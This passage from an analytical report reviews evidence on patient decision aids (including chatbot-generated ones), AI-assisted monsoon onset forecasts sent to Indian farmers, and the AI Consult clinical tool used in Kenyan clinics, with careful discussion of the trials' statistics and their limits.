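Patients with the full aid scored 84 out of 100 on the quality of the decision process, compared with 71 for the others. Of those with the full aid, 91% had the treatment they had said they preferred, compared with 76% of the others. Six to nine months later, they had less regret (18 against 27 out of 100) and healthier knees (70 against 47). Appointments took about as long in both groups.

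The knee result is hard to explain, because about the same share of each group had surgery and their knees were equally healthy at three months. The aid may have helped direct surgery to the patients who would benefit most, but the trial did not establish that. Everyone also knew which group they were in, and patients rated their own knees. The result may also have come from the preference exercise rather than the forecast, since the same patients received both.

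The forecast also can't show how a particular patient would do without surgery, because the program learned only from people who had the operation. The house seller would be in a similar position if he knew exactly what today's offer was worth but had only a general leaflet about waiting.

### Aids from language models

Anyone can now ask a chatbot for a decision aid. For *Digital Patient Decision Aids for Endometriosis Management* (2026), Pittet, Delvallée and colleagues used a one-sentence prompt in October 2025 to request one from the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity. Endometriosis causes pain and infertility, and no treatment is best for everyone. The researchers judged the five results, along with five aids made by health experts, against international quality standards.

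All five chatbots described the condition, the decision and the options. Four included complementary treatments, which many patients use, while only one of the expert aids did. But only one chatbot explicitly covered fertility treatment, and only one cited any evidence. None indicated how uncertain the outcomes were or gave a date. The expert aids also had failings, since only one listed the sources for its medical content and only one had any published evaluation. A more detailed prompt might have produced better chatbot aids, but patients can't easily ask for information they don't know is missing.

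In *Patient-Centered RAG for Oncology Visit Aid*, Liu, An and Mihalcea (2025) turned an established printed guide for men with prostate cancer into an interactive one. The system looks up source material before it writes. In a small study with one clinical expert, it scored 6.8 out of 7 for faithfulness to the medical facts.

Barbaric, Benseler and colleagues (2026) had less reassuring results with OpenAI's o3 model in *An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis*. Three specialists rated the model's output for ten real cases of childhood arthritis. They found 97% of its output acceptable for safety and for attention to the patient's preferences, but only 70% for the choice of treatment and 60% for factual consistency. In three cases the model proposed restarting a drug alone, although the patient had previously done well only when taking it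 with another drug.

The specialists were an inconsistent standard for judging the model, though. The model recommended the same treatment as any one specialist in 10% of cases, and the specialists agreed with each other in 10% of cases or fewer. When experts differ this much, a tool that recommends a single treatment makes the choice look more settled than it is. The 34 patients in the study mostly saw the model as a way to prepare for appointments. One feared that it would give people a "false sense of superior knowledge" and cause friction with their doctors.

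Two randomized trials measured how chatbots affect patients' decisions. In *Chatbot Use by Patients Seeking Urogynecologic Consultation*, Wood, O'Sullivan and Tunitsky-Bitton (2026) assigned 125 patients to use ChatGPT-4o before their first appointment, after it, or not at all. Decisional conflict was the same in all three groups, both straight away and three months later. It was low to begin with, so there was little for a chatbot to improve. The chatbot's answers were at the reading level of the last two years of American high school, whereas the educational part of the knee aid was written at the level of a child of about twelve.

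Lum, Dallas-Orr and colleagues (2026), in *Conversations in Health-Literacy using AI-Technology in OsteoArthritis (CHAT-OA)*, tested a chatbot tailored to each patient's diagnosis and goals. Among the first 51 patients, those who used it before seeing a surgeon felt clearer about their values, scoring 8 on a scale of uncertainty, compared with 23 for the others. The two groups did not differ reliably on several other parts of the questionnaire, and with so few patients, the gains could shrink in the full results.

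Today's models are stronger than the ones in these studies, so they may make fewer factual errors. A better model might not have changed Wood and colleagues' result, because their patients weren't confused in the first place.

### Why few clinics use them

Most patients never see a decision aid. *Wilfully out of sight?*, a 2016 review of cancer decision aids, examined why they were so little used despite so much evidence supporting them. German law encourages the use of decision aids, but *AI-enabled clinical decision support systems* describes a wide gap between the law and everyday practice.

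Lack of time is a common explanation for why decision aids go unused. *The Implementation of Shared Decision-Making Using Patient Decision Aid Tools* names consultation time as a key obstacle in breast cancer care. Jenkins, in *Benefits of using decision aids highlighted in updated Cochrane review*, reports that aids do not substantially lengthen consultations. But an extra minute and a half per consultation would add 45 minutes to the day of a doctor who used an aid with 30 patients, and the patients would get most of the benefit. Giving patients the aid before the visit avoids this, but someone has to remember to send it.

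Some doctors may not welcome patients using decision aids. One young person with arthritis told Barbaric and colleagues that any suggestion they found online got the reply "Don't be Googling stuff". Other participants expected their doctors to be delighted.

Aids also go out of date. Pittet and colleagues excluded one from their review because its owners had withdrawn it after a guideline changed. *Appraising the Quality of Patient Decision Aids for Brain and Heart Health* found that only 24 of 51 aids met all seven essential quality standards, and a third had no policy for updates. A language model could redraft an aid within minutes of a new guideline, which would remove much of the work, but someone would still have to check the numbers. The aids would also need dates, since patients could not have told when any of the five chatbot aids for endometriosis was written.

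## Monsoon forecasts for farmers

A farmer who depends on the monsoon has to choose what to plant, how much of it and when, before anyone knows when the rains will start. The farmer pays for seed, fertilizer and labour long before the harvest, and seedlings that sprout after an early shower can die in the dry spell that follows. The farmer lacks an accurate belief about the weather, which a good forecast could supply.

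The monsoon's start date affects crop yields even when total rainfall doesn't change. In *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025) used Indian district records from 1997 to 2022 to estimate that a delay of about a week and a half cuts rice yields by 1 to 1.7% and cotton yields by 2.6 to 4.3%.

### What a forecast is worth

A forecast's value to a decision-maker is the average result with it minus the average result without it. Suppose a farmer has one field and can plant either cotton or millet, with these invented profits:

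| Crop | Rains start early | Rains start late |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton | $600 | $0 |
| Millet | $300 | $200 |

The farmer thinks early and late rains are equally likely. Cotton pays $300 on average and millet $250, so without a forecast he plants cotton every year. With a perfect forecast, he would plant cotton before early rains and millet before late ones, and average $400. The forecast is therefore worth $100 a year to him, all of it from late years, when he plants millet instead of cotton.

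Real forecasts are less certain. Suppose that in half of all years the forecast gives an 80% chance of early rains, and in the other half a 20% chance. At 80% he plants cotton, which pays $480 on average. At 20% he plants millet, which pays $220. His overall average is $350, so this forecast is worth $50. A forecast that only gives 45% or 55% is worth nothing to him, because cotton is the better choice whenever the chance of early rains is above 40%, and he would plant it every year anyway.

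The same forecast can be worth different amounts to his neighbours. One believes that early rains are unlikely and always plants millet, so she gains from hearing that they are likely. Another would lose his land if he earned nothing this year, so an 80% chance of early rains may not be enough to make him risk cotton. In that case, the forecast changes nothing for him.

### The Telangana trial

In 2022 Burlig and colleagues ran a randomized trial in 250 villages in Telangana, a state in south-central India. They chose villages with little irrigation and surveyed about five farmers in each. They offered a monsoon forecast in 100 villages and nothing in another 100. In the other 50 they offered insurance that paid out if the rains came at least 15 days late.

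The forecast came from a research institute in Potsdam, Germany, which uses climate data from the preceding months to predict when the monsoon will reach Telangana. The method is statistical and does not use an AI weather model. Farmers heard that the forecast had been within a week of the true date in 37 of the past 50 years and correct in each of the last ten.

In May, fieldworkers working with ICRISAT, a crop research organization well known in the area, told farmers that the monsoon would probably start between 11 and 19 June, pause for about ten days and then continue. Farmers had to bid for the forecast, which turned out to be correct. Prices were low enough that almost anyone willing to pay something got it, and over 85% took it.

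The researchers used beans to measure what each farmer had expected beforehand. Each farmer got ten beans, one for each of the past ten years, and laid them out across local calendar periods of about two weeks to show when the monsoon had arrived. The farmer then moved the beans to show when it might arrive that year. Seven beans in one period and three in the next would mean a 70% chance that the monsoon would arrive in the first period and a 30% chance that it would arrive in the second.

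When the fieldworkers repeated the exercise in June, farmers in the control villages were off by about ten days on average, and those in the forecast villages were about two and a half days closer to the true date. Farmers in the forecast villages had shifted their estimates towards the forecast without fully adopting it, which is sensible when a forecast is sometimes wrong.

### Good news and bad news

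Burlig and colleagues divided the farmers into thirds by when they had expected the monsoon to arrive. The forecast was for a monsoon of average timing, so it was bad news for the third who had expected the earliest rains and good news for the third who had expected the latest. The table compares each third with farmers in the control villages who had held similar expectations. Figures in bold are statistically significant at the 5% level.

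| Outcome | Bad news | As expected | Good news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land planted | **−22%** | −3% | +21% |
| Spending on seed, labour and other inputs | −9% | −4% | **+31%** |
| Share growing a cash crop | +1.5 points | +4.5 points | **+17 points** |
| Harvest by weight | **−25%** | −16% | +22% |
| Farm profit | −$401 | −$119 | −$65 |
| Share with a business outside farming | +6 points | +1 point | −5 points |
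| Profit from such a business | +$80 | +$17 | −$44 |

Farmers who got good news spent more and were more likely to grow crops for sale, while those who got bad news planted less land. Several of the individual figures are uncertain, but the two groups clearly differed in land planted, spending and cash crops. Businesses outside farming seem to have been more common among farmers who got bad news than among those who got good news, as one would expect if people turn to other work when farming looks poor. However, only 14% of the control farmers had such a business, and those differences could be chance.

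The researchers had planned to split farmers into two groups, but about 40% of the farmers had expected a date within the forecast's range. They later divided the farmers into thirds instead. Other groupings gave similar results.

### Whether the farmers gained

The evidence that farmers ended up better off is much weaker. Farmers who received good news spent $442 more on inputs but made no more profit. Burlig and colleagues attribute this partly to floods in early July, which were unrelated to the monsoon's start date. Among the 46% of farmers who reported no flood losses, the good-news group harvested 57% more than its controls and made about $500 more profit, though the profit difference could be due to chance. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, and leaving out farmers with flood losses may distort the result because farmers who plant more also have more to lose in a flood.

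The results for the bad-news group are harder to explain. These farmers made $401 less from farming than people who had also expected early rains but were not told otherwise. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and the extra $80 they made from other business would not have made up for it. Yet the same group had the largest gain on an index of consumption, assets, livestock and savings. Across all the forecast villages, food consumption per person rose by 7% and the index rose by a small amount, 0.06 standard deviations. The rise in food consumption is no longer significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested.

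A single season may not show whether forecasts help farmers. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, give the example of a correct forecast of an 80% chance of flooding in a year when no flood comes. A trial that year would record what farmers spent on precautions but none of the losses that precautions prevent in other years. A cautious farmer might also earn less by buying drought-tolerant seed with a lower average yield, but still be glad of the protection.

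Aitken and colleagues therefore propose measuring whether farmers change their decisions, which is easier to detect than a change in income. By that measure, the Telangana forecast clearly worked. But a changed decision is better only if the probabilities are right and the farmer understands them. The measure would also include a farmer who changed his plans because he thought a 30% chance of rain meant that it wouldn't rain.

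### Cheaper forecasts from AI weather models

Conventional forecasts simulate the physics of the atmosphere on supercomputers that many poorer countries can't afford. An AI weather model learns from decades of records how the atmosphere changes over a short step, often six hours, then repeats that step until it reaches the forecast date. According to *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026), this method takes orders of magnitude less computing, and several of the best models are free to use.

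The models are also easier to test because they take little computing power to run. The monsoon starts once a year in any one place, so a few recent seasons provide little evidence. Masiwal and colleagues could rerun most of the models on seasons as far back as 1965 and compare the results with India's rain-gauge records.

They tested six AI models and one leading physics-based model. For forecasts of the monsoon's onset up to 15 days ahead in India's main monsoon region, most models' average error was about two days smaller than that of the historical average date. Beyond 15 days, most were no better than the average date, although a few stayed useful for about three weeks. The models that gave probabilities were overconfident, meaning the onset came less often than their probabilities implied.

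The historical average is an easy standard for a forecast to beat, because farmers already know more than that. If the rains haven't come by 26 June, a farmer can rule out all the earlier dates. For one region, Aitken and colleagues calculated that ruling out past dates raises the chance of onset in the following week from 9% to 42%. More than a week ahead, the AI models on their own did not reliably beat this corrected estimate, so sending out their raw forecasts could have left some farmers worse informed.

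The team combined two AI models with the corrected historical record and varied the weight on each depending on how far ahead they were forecasting. They scored the result by the squared gap between each probability and what happened. In tests on 2000 to 2024, the combination scored about 15% better than the corrected record one week ahead and slightly better four weeks ahead.

### Messages to 38 million farmers

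India's agriculture ministry used this system in 2025. According to IANS's *Govt deploys AI tools to improve crop productivity, farmer livelihoods*, the ministry sent text messages in five languages to 38.8 million farmers in 13 states. The weekly forecasts gave the probability that the local rains would start in each of the next four weeks.

The season was an unusually good test because the monsoon reached the mainland on 24 May, eight days early, and then stalled for more than two weeks. Farmers who sowed because of the early start risked losing their crops. Masiwal and colleagues report that both AI models had predicted the stall in forecasts started on 20 May. The combined forecasts were about 20% better than the plain historical record on the same squared-gap score.

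Nobody has shown how the messages affected farmers' incomes. In a telephone survey in two of the states, 31–52% of farmers said they had adjusted their planting decisions, but such a survey can't show what they would have done without the forecast. Precision Development, which helped prepare the messages, quotes its co-founder, the economist Michael Kremer, as estimating that the messages would probably earn farmers more than $100 for every dollar the government spent. This is a projection by someone who worked on the project. It could be right, since a text message costs so little that even a tiny average benefit would produce a high ratio.

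*How AI Weather Forecasts Are Transforming Farming In Telangana* (Kulkarni, 2026) reports a World Bank claim that AI forecasts saved small farmers in Telangana up to $560. The Telangana trial does not support that figure, because it did not use an AI weather model and found no clear rise in savings.

India's weather service has since launched its own forecasting system, which combines AI with conventional models. According to Outlook Business, it issues forecasts every Wednesday for individual blocks (subdivisions of a district), up to four weeks ahead and with an error of about four days. These forecasts are far more local than those of 2025, which covered squares roughly 200 kilometres across.

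### A probability instead of a crop

None of these forecasts includes a crop recommendation. Aitken and colleagues argue that the forecaster can't choose well for farmers because he doesn't know which of them have irrigation, savings or a relative with a steady job. A family that lives entirely off its field may refuse a 30% risk that the first rains will fail, while a family with a salary might reasonably accept it.

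They also prove that accurate probabilities are at least as useful, on average, as any simpler message made from them. For example, if the chance of early rains is 45%, it is true that the rains will probably be late, but telling the cotton farmer only that may lead him to plant millet, when cotton would have earned him $25 more on average.

The government sometimes recommends specific crops. In July 2026, after a delayed monsoon, officials advised farmers to switch to quick-growing crops that need less water, such as maize and pearl millet, according to The Pioneer's *Monsoon rains to pick up in July, boost kharif crop sowing* (2026). Advice like this takes less effort to use than a forecast alone, and it may suit most farmers in a dry year. But it doesn't account for differences in their land and needs.

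Farmers have to work to interpret and use a probability, as patients do when they read a decision aid. The only remedy Aitken and colleagues found was careful wording, which the project developed partly through focus groups. Farmers can also defer to the forecast about the weather, and some will accept the stated probability without question, but they still have to decide what to plant.

The forecasters make some judgements for farmers, such as what counts as the start of the monsoon. They defined it as the first wet spell not followed by a long dry spell within 30 days, because a false start can kill a crop. Forecasting the first heavy shower would have been easier but much less useful.

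### Wrong forecasts and trust

Farmers in the Telangana trial trusted the forecast more as the season went on. Those who had flood losses rated their trust at 7.1 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.8 for the others, so they apparently didn't blame a forecast of the start date for a later flood. But the forecast was right that year, so the trial can't show how people react when it is wrong.

A forecast that is right in 37 years out of 50 has about a 60% chance of missing at least once in any three years. At that rate, a run of ten correct years, like the recent one farmers heard about, would happen only about 5% of the time. The run reflects either a real improvement or a good deal of luck, and if it was luck, farmers may be shocked by the first miss.

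Some errors also do more harm than others. Masiwal and colleagues point out that a false alarm can lead a farmer to sow much too early and lose the whole crop. A model with a small average error can still produce too many false alarms. After one such loss, a farmer would have good reason to ignore the next message even if the system was accurate overall.

Stating a probability is more honest, but it makes the forecast harder for a farmer to check. Events forecast with a 30% chance should happen three times in ten. A ministry can test that across many districts and decades, but a farmer sees one monsoon a year and may reasonably conclude from a single lost crop that the forecast was wrong.

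In 2025, the rains had started, by the farming definition, in seven of the forecast areas before any message went out. In five others, farmers got a forecast of the onset one to three days after it had happened. The ministry kept sending messages until the weather service declared the monsoon, which it does using a different definition. Aitken and colleagues left these forecasts out when they measured accuracy. That is reasonable for assessing the model, but it omits forecasts that farmers received.

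Farmers may also blame one forecast for another's mistake. In May 2026 the weather service predicted that the monsoon would reach Kerala, on India's southern tip, by 26 May, five days early (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, 2026, *When the rains miss ‘Ashar’*). It arrived late (Sangomla, 2026, *Monsoon 2026 has arrived, but India’s rain season begins under El Niño*). This prediction was separate from the local forecasts, and the date in Kerala is a poor guide to the date elsewhere. But a farmer who hears both forecasts from the government could easily confuse the two.

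### Farmers who cannot act on the news

Farmers can act on good news about the monsoon only if they can pay for more seed and labour. In Telangana, those who did so spent an extra $442 on average, nearly a third of what a typical control farmer spent on inputs in the whole season. Bad news is most useful to farmers who can earn money another way, but few of those in Telangana had a business outside farming. Saha and colleagues describe smallholders with little irrigation whose sowing window is shrinking, which makes them less able to delay sowing even when a forecast gives them reason to wait.

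A forecast can be equally accurate for everyone and still help better-off people most. Masiwal and colleagues suggest that farmers without savings might plant only when the probability of lasting rain is very high. That may be a sound decision for them, but it means most forecasts won't change what they do.

Insurance might help more farmers act on good news from a forecast. In the trial, insured farmers who had expected early or average rains invested more than similar farmers without insurance, so fear of a bad season had probably been holding them back. Insured farmers who had expected late rains did not invest more. No village got both the forecast and the insurance, so the trial can't show whether insurance would make farmers more likely to act on good news.

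## AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

Clinicians have minutes to decide, far less than the weeks farmers had to think about a monsoon forecast. Vyonne Njeri and her colleagues at a clinic in Nairobi sometimes treat as many as six people in an hour, according to NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*. The patients' complaints vary widely, and there is often no specialist to ask. A clinician in this position has little time for a decision aid or a table of probabilities, and she might get more from a tool that interrupts only when she seems to be making a mistake.

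AI Consult is a tool of this kind, built by Penda Health with OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. Penda runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training plus a supervised year and diagnoses and prescribes without a doctor. Two large studies of AI Consult together covered nearly 50,000 visits. Doctors who read the records thought that clinicians with the tool made better decisions, but neither study showed that these clinicians' patients had better outcomes.

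### Advice at the press of a button

In the first version of AI Consult, which Penda introduced in February 2024, clinicians pressed a button to get advice. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of visits in which they pressed it rose from 4% to 47% over eight months. Clinicians often didn't ask for advice when a case looked familiar. But a clinician who has mistaken a serious case for a familiar one won't ask either, so Obong'o and colleagues recommend looking for designs that don't depend on clinicians asking.

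For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), doctors reviewed 1,469 visits in which clinicians had used the button to ask for advice. In 62% of them, the advice led to no change in the notes. Clinicians acted on 22% of the advice that could have made a patient safer, but on 58% of the 115 recommendations that the reviewers considered harmful. A later check found that most of the more serious harmful recommendations were omissions, such as endorsing a mistake already in the clinician's notes. Clinicians could follow such advice without changing their plans, which may partly explain why they acted on harmful advice more often.

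### From a typed note to a warning

The second version, from January 2025, runs in the background of every visit. The clinician fills in fields in the electronic record, starting with the patient's main complaint, followed by clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medicines. Each time she leaves a field, the software sends GPT-4o everything in the record so far except the patient's name. It adds instructions that summarize the clinical guidelines, describe how Penda works and give examples of problems of each severity. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

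Green means no concerns and appears as a tick. Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red means a serious concern and appears as a pop-up, which she must acknowledge before continuing. She can still keep her decision. If she changes it, the software checks the record again.

OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a patient whose blood test showed anaemia. The clinician overlooked the result, which was already in the record, and recorded only tonsillitis. After AI Consult flagged the anaemia, the clinician added it to the diagnosis.

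Njeri thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold, until AI Consult showed a yellow warning to check his heart because it was beating fast. She then listened to his heart, heard an abnormal sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

### Changing when the warnings appear

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda arrived at this design. Penda first tried checking the record when the patient left for the laboratory or the pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and taking it back was awkward. Checking too early doesn't work either, because the notes are unfinished and the model flags gaps that the clinician was about to fill. Leaving a field is a reasonable sign that she has finished with it.

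This trigger also caused trouble at first. If a red warning appeared while a clinician was typing in the next field, acknowledging it set off a check of her half-written notes, which could produce another red warning, and so on. Penda fixed this before the launch. Once many clinicians were using the tool at once, the answers became too slow to be useful, and engineers had to bring the average response time down to under three seconds. Penda considered speed more important than the better reasoning of slower models.

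Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. Penda coached them to write during the visit, which was a big change for some of them.

### Changing how serious a problem must be

When people get too many warnings that aren't worth reading, they start ignoring warnings, which is called alert fatigue. In early tests, AI Consult gave red warnings for gaps in the patient's history. These warnings were reasonable, but filling every gap would have required far longer notes than Penda's clinicians normally write, so Penda relaxed the standard. It also stopped warnings about missing blood pressure readings for children, which its clinics don't routinely take. Missing vital signs in general still triggered a red warning, because clinicians need these measurements to choose tests and make a diagnosis.

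Penda adjusted this threshold by rewriting the definitions and examples in the model's instructions, since no single setting controls it. Before the designers added the green tick to show that all was well, clinicians who saw no warning waited in case one was coming.

### The 2025 study

Penda and OpenAI tested the new version in 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. They randomly gave about half the clinicians in each clinic access to AI Consult, and the study covered 39,849 visits. The main results cover visits from 1 March, because February was set aside for getting used to the tool and fixing it.

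To count errors, Korom and colleagues had 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, review the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits. The doctors didn't know about AI Consult or which clinicians had it. They rated the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. Clinicians with AI Consult made 32% fewer errors in taking the history, 10% fewer in choosing tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment.

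These are relative reductions. The study's other figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. A treatment error rate above 50% suggests that the doctors applied a demanding standard. UCSF's *AI-based clinical support in the real world* warns that the unusually high starting rates and the non-standard measure of diagnostic errors may have inflated the reductions.

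The doctors often disagreed. When two of them rated the same visit, their treatment scores were within one point of each other 67% of the time, which is a loose standard on a five-point scale. They agreed on whether there was any error only somewhat more often than they would by chance. But random disagreement doesn't favour either group, and it usually makes a real difference between them harder to see.

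A greater worry is that the doctors saw only what clinicians had written. A clinician who asked the right questions but didn't write down the answers would have scored badly. By the end of the study, the typical note was 600 characters long with AI Consult and 490 without it. When language models rated the same kind of records, they found a larger fall in treatment errors, of about 20%. Korom and colleagues suggest this may be because a language model had also guided the writing of the notes.

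The same ratings can also be used to check the warnings. The table shows how often the doctors found an error, grouped by the last colour AI Consult gave for that part of the visit.

| Last colour | Diagnostic error | Treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 21% | 34% |

The colours contain information about errors, but not enough to show whether a particular case has one. The doctors found no error in more than half of the diagnoses that ended in red, and they found an error in a third of the treatments that ended in green. Turning some of those greens into warnings would catch more errors but also cause more interruptions.

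OpenAI paid for the study, chose the doctors and took part in the analysis. The random assignment and blind rating limit how much this could have affected the results, but OpenAI's involvement is still a reason to want an independent test.

### Did the clinicians learn?

In the first month, clinicians with AI Consult left a red warning unresolved at the end of 35–40% of visits, about the same as in the comparison group, where the software recorded the colours without showing them. Penda then arranged coaching by respected colleagues and told clinicians how they ranked at resolving red warnings. The share of visits that ended with one unresolved fell to 20% with AI Consult and stayed at 40% without it. The fall in treatment errors was 13% in this period, compared with 4% in February.

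The share of visits with a red warning on the first check of some part of the record also fell, from 45% to 35%. In the comparison group it stayed between 45% and 50%. Clinicians with the tool had apparently begun to avoid certain mistakes before any warning appeared. Changes to the instructions can't explain the difference, since they applied to both groups.

That is encouraging, given the common worry that clinicians who rely on AI lose their skills. But the measure comes from AI Consult itself, so it would also fall if clinicians had learned to write notes the model accepts. Nobody tested the clinicians afterwards without the tool, although Callaway and colleagues ran that kind of test on the players of their spider game.

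### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) then tested whether patients benefit. The trial, funded by the Gates Foundation, ran in all 16 clinics from 22 April to 16 July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients.

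Research assistants telephoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis or a death. Two family doctors, who didn't know which group a patient was in, reviewed each possible failure and judged whether it counted.

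Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Odds are the number of failures divided by the number of non-failures, and an odds ratio below 1 means the odds of failure were lower with AI Consult. The best estimate is therefore that the tool cut the odds of failure by 23%, but the data are also compatible with anything from a 45% cut to an 8% increase.

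### How the raw and adjusted figures can disagree

The raw figures slightly favour the clinicians without AI Consult, while the adjusted figure favours those with it. This can happen when the two groups work in different places. Here is an invented example with two clinics, one of which has much sicker patients:

| Clinic | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 60 of 2,000 (3.0%) |
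| Healthier patients | 20 of 2,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both together | 60 of 3,000 (2.0%) | 68 of 3,000 (2.3%) |

The AI group does better in each clinic but worse overall, because two-thirds of its patients come from the clinic where failure is common. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Comparing patients within each clinic removes the problem.

The trial had this kind of imbalance because the researchers randomised clinicians, not patients. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with AI Consult and 401 saw one without. At the Pipeline clinic, the figures were 90 and 585. If failures were more common in clinics like Zimmerman, the raw totals would make AI Consult look worse than it was. The adjustment also allows for differences between individual clinicians, so a few clinicians with many failures can't dominate the result.

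The adjusted figure is the better guide and was the trial's main analysis. The estimates favoured AI Consult in 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker support than it sounds because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average across clinics. The raw figures don't show that AI Consult harmed patients. NPR reported "a 23% decrease in treatment failures", but a reader could easily miss that this estimate is uncertain and that the AI Consult group had more failures in the raw figures.

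### Better ratings, similar prescriptions

A panel of family doctors also reviewed the records of 2,000 visits. They rated the diagnoses, notes and treatment plans of clinicians with AI Consult more highly than those of clinicians without it, with odds ratios of about 1.7 for each. If 60% of diagnoses reached a certain rating without the tool, an odds ratio of 1.74 would raise the share to about 72%. In this report's terms, these ratings show augmentation, at least in the written records. The trial can't show complementarity because nobody rated GPT-4o working alone.

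The trial's more specific measures differed little between the two groups. Among patients with a fever, 76% got antibiotics with AI Consult and 79% without it. By the panel's standard, clinicians made the right decision about antibiotics for 42% of these patients with the tool and 46% without it. Clinicians in both groups were about equally likely to prescribe malaria drugs wrongly, to diagnose high blood pressure in adults, and to diagnose malnutrition in children.

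Some of these comparisons involve so few patients that a worthwhile improvement could have gone undetected. Only 315 patients had a fever that qualified them for the antibiotic measure, and 59 got malaria drugs. Antibiotic spending across all patients did fall, by 15 cents per patient, possibly because clinicians chose cheaper antibiotics.

### What happened after 1,000 red warnings

The panel examined 1,000 visits that had produced a red warning. It rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573, and not at all in 232. The panel considered the clinician's response justified in 284 cases and unjustified in 716.

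Clinicians refused the advice outright only 232 times, so most of the unjustified responses, at least 289, must have come from clinicians who followed it in part. A clinician might add a missing diagnosis to the record but not treat it. Clinicians therefore usually responded to the pop-up in some way, but often inadequately. Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives to use the tool during the trial.

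### Why patients may not have measurably benefited

The trial was too small to detect a realistic benefit. Its designers chose a sample size that could detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. If the 13% fall in treatment errors in the 2025 study was real and failures fell by the same proportion, there would be only 2.6 fewer failures per 1,000 patients. This estimate is generous, because some patients fail to recover for reasons unrelated to the clinician. Detecting a difference of that size would take roughly 130,000 patients under the trial's own assumptions. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, gave NPR a similar figure of about 139,000.

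The trial's results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, which easily includes 2.6 fewer. We would therefore expect the trial to show no clear gain whether AI Consult worked as well as the 2025 study suggests or did nothing for patients.

Failures are rare partly because most of the patients had mild illnesses. Alastair Denniston, another of the trial's authors, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many common conditions get better on their own. Someone with a cold will recover whether or not the clinician prescribes a useless antibiotic. Other mistakes do harm only after the 14 days. Untreated high blood pressure, for example, can take years to cause a stroke.

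Patients' behaviour can make good care look worse. In the 2025 study, 12.3% of patients who received only appropriate medicines went elsewhere for more care, compared with 7.9% of those who received inappropriate ones. Korom and colleagues think patients were judging whether they got the medicine they felt they needed. In the trial, a patient who returned because he didn't get the antibiotic he expected might have counted as a treatment failure.

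Another possibility is that AI Consult improved the notes more than the care. The best evidence comes from Nigeria. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar kind of help at two clinics there. Health workers wrote a plan for each patient, received feedback from a language model and could then revise the plan. Doctors at the clinics saw and treated the same patients, and compared the plans without knowing which ones the model had influenced.

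Abaluck and colleagues found that health workers changed their prescriptions for more than half the patients after receiving feedback. Academic doctors who later read the notes preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had seen the patients found little or no improvement. The feedback led health workers to drop malaria tests that would have been negative and to add tests for anaemia and urinary infections, without significantly increasing the number of cases they found.

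In Kenya, the longer notes and the nearly unchanged prescribing fit this explanation, but it can't explain all of the improvement. The pharmacy dispenses the medicines listed in the recorded treatment plan, and in the 2025 study the doctors found fewer wrong medicines among patients of clinicians with AI Consult. The anaemia and the heart defect were also real discoveries. Having doctors examine the same patients at Penda, as in Nigeria, would be the most direct way to find out how much of the improvement is real.

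Ignored warnings probably reduced the benefit as well. During the 2025 study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after AI Consult had produced several red warnings recommending oxygen. It is unclear whether the clinician saw them, because red warnings did not yet appear reliably. A better model would not have helped in that case. Models stronger than GPT-4o could catch some of the errors it marked green. But the panel already considered 92% of the red advice sound, so for red warnings, improving how clinicians respond would help more than improving the advice.

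The comparison group may also have learned from AI Consult. Clinicians with and without it worked side by side, and one told Korom and colleagues of a "ripple effect" on the notes of clinicians who didn't have it. The trial also began four days after the 2025 study ended, so some clinicians in its comparison group had probably just spent weeks using the tool. If they had learned from it, the trial would underestimate the tool's benefit.

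### What the help costs

In the trial, the model cost about four cents per patient, or $40 per 1,000 patients. If the best estimate of five fewer failures per 1,000 is right, that comes to $8 per failure avoided, not counting the cost of building and running the software. The savings on antibiotics alone exceeded the cost of the model.

The clinicians' time could cost much more. In the 2025 study, the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it, and the difference was greatest in visits with many checks. An extra 3.4 minutes per visit adds up to 57 hours over 1,000 patients. In the trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups. Clinicians may have become used to the tool or spent less time on its warnings.

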